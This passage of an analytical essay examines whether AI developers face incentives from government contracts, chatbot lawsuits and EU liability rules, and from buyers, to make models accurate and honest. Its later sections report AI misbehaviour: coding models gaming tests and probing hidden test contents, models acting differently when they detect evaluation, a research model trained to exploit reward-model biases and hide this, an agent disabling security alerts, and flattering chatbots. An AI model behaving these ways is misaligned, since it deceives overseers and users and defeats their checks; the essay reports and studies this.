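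Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

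### The "supply chain risk" designation

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

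Congress created this label so that the Department could exclude suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage its systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, made the written case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael argued that restrictive terms amounted to a veto over operations, and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He later added that Anthropic had wanted the Department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei had already told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

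On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a more careful argument for the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but it does not explain why a caterer or shipbuilder that works for the military should have to stop using Claude in its own offices. In court, the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of his order.

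### What other developers and customers did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Lin did not have to rule on OpenAI's terms, so her order does not settle whether Amodei was right. Under Hegseth's January instruction, any such contract should have included the "any lawful use" term. A group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

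Anthropic's customers also reacted. More than 100 companies told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for work it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration.

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's yearly sales at the rate of early 2026. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because they would also drive away contractors. A developer watching this would have learned that refusing the largest buyer can cost far more than the value of the contract.

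### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explain why the results differed.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
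|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, about sabotage by an "adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, about manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

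Lin found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could access a running system, and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic's future updates. Lin replied that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

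Steptoe reports that the appeals court's majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on the Department's fear that people could die if the model refused during an operation. This reasoning did not require the supplier to be hostile. In Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

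The majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). At the hearing in May, two judges stressed that Claude was unpredictable, and one called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Much the same is true of every large language model, so the argument could apply to any developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

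As of late November 2026, Anthropic had won one case and lost the other. Lin's ruling blocks the first designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the agencies' enforcement of Trump's order. The second designation stands, so the Department can still require its contractors to remove Claude from the work they do for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider its loss, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

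### Rewarding accuracy while penalising caution

The government had no complaint about the quality of Claude's work. Apart from the dispute over limits, Anthropic reported only positive feedback from its government customers, and other agencies kept working with the company. In April 2026, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. OMB wants models to be truthful and to admit uncertainty. Making Claude more accurate would please both OMB and the Pentagon.

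The Pentagon wanted a model that does whatever the law allows, rather than a cautious one, and left it to the military to judge when the model is not good enough. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, confirmed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her decision does not stop it from buying only from developers that set no limits.

Anthropic's two bans were contract terms, so dropping them would not have changed how Claude answers anyone. But the appeals court also counted the model's refusals against the company, which gives developers a reason to train models that refuse less, at least in the versions they sell to the government. The refusals came from the commercial version, so a developer might decide to make that version refuse less too.

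The dispute may also discourage developers from being honest about their models' limits. The first document OMB requires from a vendor is its acceptable use policy, which sets out what the model is not suitable for. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model was not reliable enough for one lethal use, and the warning helped get it excluded. A developer with similar doubts might now leave them out of its documents.

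Private customers may have responded differently, since Ramp credits part of Anthropic's growth to public support for the company in this dispute. A developer that refuses may therefore lose one buyer and gain others, although few companies could afford to take that risk.

### The EU's model clauses

Public buyers can also write safeguards into their contracts. The European Union has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, follows the EU's AI Act. It requires the supplier to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. The parties also specify in an annex how accurate the system should be and how they will measure this, which gives the buyer a more definite standard to enforce than OMB's instruction to be truthful.

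The clauses are voluntary and leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract, so a supplier that misses its accuracy target may face a small penalty or none. They also do not show how a European defence ministry would have treated Anthropic, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. M-26-04 is the closer American comparison, since it also leaves out national security systems. A European benefits office that uses the clauses pays its supplier to build in a human check, while an American agency that follows M-26-04 asks mainly for documents about the model's truthfulness and neutrality.

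## Lawsuits against developers over consumer chatbots

A government agency can write its demands into a contract, and a large company can try to negotiate. Most ChatGPT users have free accounts under OpenAI's standard terms, so suing is their main way to make the company pay for a mistake. People who have never used a chatbot can also sue if it spreads something false about them.

Jake Moffatt's claim was against Air Canada, the company that deployed the chatbot. In these suits, injured people can sue the developer directly, because OpenAI, Google and Character.AI run consumer services on models they built themselves. It is less clear whether courts will make the developer pay, and whether building a better model is the cheapest way for it to avoid paying.

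### Walters v. OpenAI: how disclaimers helped the developer

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

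Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the decision:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.
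2. Walters did not show that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.
3. Walters could not recover any damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it on the first two grounds, because they affected what Riehl could reasonably believe and counted as evidence that OpenAI had been careful. According to *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations*, Cason wrote that the warnings "negate any possibility" that a jury could find actual malice. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman harshly criticizes this lawsuit and observes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim,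 there is no point in bringing more such claims.

A rule that lets warnings defeat most claims could make it unprofitable for developers to reduce errors. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 false statements a year about real people, each would cost its developer $100,000 in damages, and halving the errors would cost $20 million a year. Without the rule, damages would total $100 million, so the developer would save $50 million by halving the errors and would do it. If a warning defeats nine claims in ten, expected damages fall to $10 million. Halving the errors then saves only $5 million, and the developer has no financial reason to do it.

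Besides warning users, OpenAI had worked to reduce false output. Its expert testified that these efforts were "industry-leading", and Walters did not challenge this. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Cason found OpenAI had gone to great lengths to train ChatGPT to make fewer errors. A developer that had done much less might have lost on this ground. Goldman objects that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard, so it will nearly always meet it. Judging care by what other developers do gives weaker developers a reason to catch up but the leader little reason to improve further.

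Cason refused to make OpenAI liable for every error. She wrote that under such a rule a developer, however careful, "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". That probably overstates the problem, since Walters had lost nothing and even strict liability would have cost OpenAI little in his case. But a developer with hundreds of millions of users would face many claims, and might respond by making its chatbot refuse to discuss living people.

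Tedone doubts that disclaimers will always protect developers so well, because users who come to trust AI will stop checking it. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, it becomes more reasonable to believe it, so a warning could give the company less protection from the errors that remain.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google: customers who believed the error

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a much stronger claim than Walters because it says it lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes how its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after Google searches showed that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the government had never sued the company.

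Wolf River and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025 over its autocomplete suggestions and its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025) reports a claimed loss of hundreds of thousands of dollars in contracts. The case could test whether a general warning works when the readers are ordinary customers who believe what they read, rather than journalists who already distrust the tool.

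The case has moved slowly. Google had it transferred from Minnesota state court to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back. Haynes Boone's undated *Defamation in the AI Age* describes that request as still pending, and reports of any ruling on the claim itself are hard to find.

Wolf River's claim may be large enough to justify a lawsuit, but the amount is trivial for Google. Google could also prevent a repeat by turning off AI summaries for searches on Wolf River's name, which would not make its summaries about other companies more accurate. In Germany, Google did not promptly make even a narrow correction of this kind. Two Munich publishers sent it a cease-and-desist letter in 2026 because its summaries had linked them to fraudulent schemes, and ASIS International (2026) reports that Google left the claims uncorrected. Heaton reported that the Regional Court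 of Munich then treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Neither court has yet given Google a reason to reduce errors that nobody notices.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies: when a chatbot is a product

Other suits allege that a chatbot harmed the person using it. Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters, many of them fictional. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Garcia's lawyers describe the case as the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

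In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the facts alleged are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. She allowed the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability to proceed but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

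Conway's most important ruling was that the app could be a product. This matters because a person injured by a defective product can often win without proving carelessness, and a seller generally cannot avoid liability with a disclaimer in its terms. But she limited the ruling to defects in the app, as distinct from the "ideas or expressions" within it (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

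Flattery is harder to classify than a missing age check, which is fairly clearly a feature of the app, or a character's opinion about a novel, which is clearly an idea. Training can give a model a general tendency to agree with its users, as a design decision would, but users encounter that tendency only in the model's words. If courts treat flattery as expression, product liability will do little to discourage it.

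Character Technologies and Google had also argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Conway replied that they had failed "to articulate why words strung together by an LLM (large language model) are speech" (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*). *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and argues that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Films and books do not adapt to one person over months, which may be a reason to treat chatbots differently, but an appeals court might well have examined the point more closely.

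No appeals court will do so in this case, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle several lawsuits, including this one. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* lists five cases, in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, all settled on confidential terms. Other developers know that such a case can survive an early challenge, but they don't know how much it costs to settle one.

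### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in spring 2025 at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family when he wrote about his distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

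OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In its reply to the court, the company said that Adam had shown risk factors for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of the product in a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

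Both sides can cite the same chat history, an advantage over many product cases. OpenAI (2025) states that it gave the transcripts to the court under seal and that the Raines chose to keep only part of them private. A company that buys a chatbot for its customers seldom gets such a complete record of what went wrong.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve California suits (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The Raines opposed coordination, and their suit had to wait for the others because Murphy paused all twelve until a judge could be assigned to the group. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, links the coordinated cases to one model, GPT-4o, in its *Case Update*.

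The lawyers who sought coordination argued that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependence. They listed persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, pressure to keep talking, and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". A generative model may never repeat a wrong answer word for word, but the same tendency can appear in many conversations. Considering twelve cases together makes such a tendency easier to see, although it also groups people whose circumstances differed greatly.

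The suits have multiplied since then. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death case against OpenAI because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI that contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

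| Case | Complaint | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | False accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | False report of a government lawsuit | No reported ruling on the claim |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death of a 14-year-old user | Settled without admission of liability |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Death of a 16-year-old user | Coordinated with eleven others, with no reported verdict |
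| Eight state attorneys general against OpenAI | Various breaches of state law | Filed in October 2026 |

Some plaintiffs were not users. One suit concerns a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, and others concern a mass shooting at Florida State University. Buyers have little reason to prevent harm to non-users, so liability could matter more here than anywhere else. In the Florida cases, OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not responsible when someone uses facts it supplied to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Conway's ruling does not bind the court that will decide these questions.

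### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited questions from regulators and recent news reports, so Garcia's suit was only one source of pressure. The ban probably protects teenagers who are honest about their age or whom the company can identify as minors, but it does not improve how the characters respond to an adult in distress.

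OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. On the day they filed, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken over long conversations, a fault that a buyer would not discover in a ten-minute test.

In October 2025 OpenAI went further and updated GPT-5, consulting more than 170 mental health professionals. It reported that the new version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. OpenAI measured this itself, and counted responses rather than harm to people. It also promised to add tests for emotional reliance to its standard checks on future models, which could benefit people who use those models through other companies' products.

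OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, ten days after Murphy's order. It had already released newer models by then, so it might have removed GPT-4o without any lawsuits. When the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued over her death, the company pointed out that she had used a model it had since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit*.

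Wan's parents allege that GPT-4o gave their daughter dangerous advice about her medication. Their lawyers point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Users can override its guidance on regulated medical advice but not its rule against reproducing copyrighted text. The lawyers argue in the complaint that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

The contrast matches what OpenAI pays for under its business contracts, which cover copyright claims without a cap but don't promise correct answers. There is also an innocent explanation, which is that a copied passage is fairly easy to recognise, while a firm ban on medical advice would block many useful answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to IBTimes UK. But if courts begin to award damages for harmful medical advice, OpenAI will have a stronger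 reason to work out which kinds of medical advice need a firm rule.

A large award could also hurt more than an ordinary commercial loss, since insurers sell little cover to AI developers.

### The uncertain protection of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The victim of a defamatory post therefore usually has to sue the person who wrote it, not the social network.

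The law counts a company as a provider of information if it is responsible even in part for creating or developing it, though developers could argue that a chatbot draws on other people's writing and responds to a user's request. No other writer had accused Walters of embezzlement, so it is hard to say who else provided that claim. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that the law would not cover AI output that goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content.

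The main cases have not settled whether Section 230 protects developers from liability for what their chatbots write. None of Cason's three grounds relied on it, and Conway's ruling dealt with free speech and product law instead. Search summaries are probably the hardest case, because they mix text from web pages with the model's own wording.

A court might protect a faithful summary of someone else's page but not an invented claim. That would reward developers for keeping their models' output close to its sources, which is part of honesty, but it would also let them repeat other people's falsehoods without liability. Protecting both would remove most of the pressure from defamation suits, while protecting neither would leave disclaimers as the developer's main defence.

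### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions still disputed in American courts. Its Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product however the seller supplies it, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

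An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which would matter in a case like the coordinated ones in California.

The rules also make faults easier to discover. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. A developer generally cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from its own update or its failure to supply a safety update. This limits a defence that would otherwise be available to companies that change their chatbots every few weeks.

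Warning labels also protect sellers less under the directive than they did in Walters's case, because a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe under its recitals. A seller cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, so if the contract-review tool from earlier examples damaged a consumer's data, its seller could not limit the claim to a year's fees.

However, the directive does not cover most of the errors that buyers of AI complain about. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, not for purely financial loss. Wolf River could not use it to claim compensation for its lost contracts, and neither could a traveller whom a chatbot misled about a refund. The directive therefore gives developers a much stronger incentive to prevent physical and psychological harm than to make their chatbots truthful.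 It also does not change liability caps between businesses.

Developers who give away software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product may be liable for it. A company that sells a companion app based on a free model could therefore have to pay for the faults of a model it did not train. This would give the company a reason to choose the model carefully, but the model's developer would not pay.

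The directive takes effect only through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Progress is uneven:

- Germany published its act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence, subject to protections for trade secrets. This could let someone who sues a deployer obtain documents from the model's developer.
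- Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).
- The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, is consulting on similar rules until January 2027. Its Law Commission expects to publish a final report late that year.

A missed deadline matters because a consumer generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. A Spanish user might have to rely on the old rules, under which lawyers long disputed whether software counts as a product. The old rules also still apply to products already on the market, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years. The overlap should be shorter in practice for AI, because developers replace their consumer models often.

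### Do consumers get the model that businesses paid for?

Consumers may benefit from what business customers demand, without suing anyone. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer usually trains one base model and adapts it for different customers. If companies pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, people who use the free chatbot could get the same improvement.

For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers, with better coding and instruction following. OpenAI said it had been adding many of the improvements to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, and a month later it gave ChatGPT's paying users access to GPT-4.1 itself.

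But the consumer version can change separately, as it did that same April, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised almost anything they wrote, including bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

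In this case, ordinary users' ratings favoured flattery, and public embarrassment led to a reversal. Consumers also want different things. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, while lawsuits over the model's behaviour accumulated.

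How much consumers inherit depends on which part of the system determines the behaviour:

| Part of the system | Do business and consumer products share it? | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Usually | Knowledge and general ability |
| Later training on human ratings and preferences | Partly | Tone, flattery, willingness to refuse or admit doubt |
| Standing instructions | Seldom | Length of replies, personality, forbidden topics |
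| App features | Seldom | Memory, age checks, reminders to return |

The design features that the California plaintiffs list include persistent memory, which is mainly part of the app, and flattery, which comes mainly from the later training. Fixing a contract-review tool or a coding assistant would not necessarily change either feature. Businesses can also usually keep their software on a fixed version of a model, so they might not notice or complain about a change in the consumer version.

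The petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. Keeping 1 per cent more of them would mean about seven million more users, which could justify a good deal of separate tuning for the consumer version. Business customers have little reason to object, because they are not paying for that version.

Accuracy therefore seems more likely than honesty or caution to spread from business to consumer products. A programmer who pays for code that runs correctly is paying partly for abilities in the base model, which can also help a student with algebra. But a model that writes excellent code can still tell a lonely user that every plan is a good one, because such flattery depends more on later training and the character the developer chose.

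When OpenAI announced that it was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to businesses that had built it into their own software. People using those businesses' products could have kept talking to GPT-4o without knowing it, and without the age checks or parental controls that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

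## Dispositions that buyers cannot see

GPT-4o's flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, so users noticed it within days. Other faults may appear only once in thousands of sessions, or only when nobody is likely to check. An AI agent that falsely reports having checked an invoice gives its owner no sign that anything went wrong. The case against relying on the market is strongest for faults like this, and it has three steps:

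1. Buyers choose a model by the behaviour they observe in trials, in published scores or in use.
2. Two models that behave alike wherever buyers look will seem equally good, so at the same price they will sell equally well.
3. Purchases therefore cannot favour a model that is honest where nobody looks over one that is dishonest there.

If honesty makes a model less productive, buyers may even favour a dishonest one. For example, an agent that silently skips a failed check finishes more tasks than one that stops to ask.

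The argument could fail in two ways. First, a fault that buyers miss in a trial may come to light later, once many customers use the model. Second, honesty that buyers can see may come with honesty that they cannot, much as accuracy came with longer answers in the simulated arithmetic market. A developer does not know which false reports its customers will catch, so the simplest approach may be to train the model to be honest everywhere. But training could instead produce a model that is honest only where someone is likely to check, and buyers could not tell the two apart.

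### What a clean trial is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions. It runs 2,000 trial sessions, checks each one carefully and finds nothing wrong. A model with the fault would pass this trial about 82 per cent of the time (0.9999 multiplied by itself 2,000 times is 0.819), and a model without it would always pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the model is faulty after all:

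(0.10 × 0.819) ÷ (0.10 × 0.819 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 8.3 per cent

The company has learned very little for its trouble.

| Clean trial sessions | Chance that a faulty model passes | Remaining chance that the model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 24,000 | 9% | 1.0% |
| Any number, if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test | 100% | 10% |

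Checking 24,000 sessions at five minutes each would take 2,000 hours. Even that would not reveal a fault in a model that always recognised a trial and behaved well during it. If the model recognised half of the 2,000 sessions as trials, the remaining chance of a fault would be about 9.1 per cent.

Real models seem to fall somewhere between these cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which can make it look better or worse than it is in use. But OpenAI found that models that scored better on one such test tended to behave better in real use, so the test still helped to compare them.

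If a faulty model and a sound one both pass the trial, the company will be equally wary of both and have no reason to pay more for the sound one.

### After ten million sessions

Wide use tests a model on far more sessions than any buyer could run. A fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions would appear about 1,000 times in ten million. If people noticed, customers could leave and the developer would have many examples to study.

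The 1,000 instances are hard to notice because they are spread out. If 2,000 companies each ran 5,000 of the sessions, about 61 per cent of them would never see the fault, 30 per cent would see it once and 9 per cent would see it more than once. A company that saw it once could easily dismiss it as bad luck. Somebody has to add the cases together, and the developer is usually best placed to do so. But under standard business contracts, it learns of many failures only if customers choose to report them.

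Developers can also monitor their own use of a model. OpenAI monitors its models' work inside the company, and disclosed that one agent had disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it had applied the instruction to monitoring notifications as well. Few buyers would think to test for that. OpenAI accepts that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use. It also considers some failures too consequential to risk in use at all.

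### The model with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could find a hidden disposition deliberately planted in a language model.

Marks and colleagues chose an objective related to flattery. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second system that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. The researchers trained a model on invented documents that described 52 such biases, for example that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited biases for which it had never received a reward.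 This suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it thought reward models liked, rather than separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three had access to the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

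A company that buys access to a commercial model is in much the same position as the fourth team, and in some ways a worse one. The researchers on that team were there only to look for something wrong, while a buyer usually wants to know whether the model can do a job.

One team's failure is weak evidence that questions alone can never reveal such an objective. The other three teams' success may also make the task look easier than it usually is, because the training data contained documents that spelled out the biases, and a tendency that arose by accident would leave no such documents. Still, the result supports the view that access matters more than effort. That is a problem for buyers, because developers have commercial reasons not to show them their training data.

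### Coding models that cheat on tests

Some dispositions are visible only to buyers who inspect a model's work. For example, a coding model often has to write a program that passes a set of automatic tests. Suppose the program should calculate postage and the tests check three parcels. An honest solution works out the price from weight and distance, while a cheating one recognises the three parcels and returns the expected prices. Both pass the tests, but the cheating solution fails on other parcels. A programmer who reads the code will see the trick at once, but a manager who looks only at the test results will not.

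In early 2025 programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this. Anthropic already knew, because it had described the behaviour in the system card, a report on tests and risks published with the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and reported that both were 65 per cent less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them.

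This is one of the better examples of the market working as optimists hope. Customers saw the fault and lost time to it, and Anthropic reduced it in the general models it sold to everyone. It is less clear how much the complaints contributed, because Anthropic had found the problem before customers began complaining.

The fault persisted in the market. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In some tasks, the model submitted intermediate answers designed to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI also acknowledged cases of cheating in its system card.

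METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

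METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Depending on which of the three a buyer saw, the same model could seem ordinary or at least 20 times more capable. A model that cheats can therefore get a better published score if the testers don't notice.

Buyers may soon be able to compare models on this fault directly, without having to discover it through their own trials. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems, published cheating rates for many models across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself.

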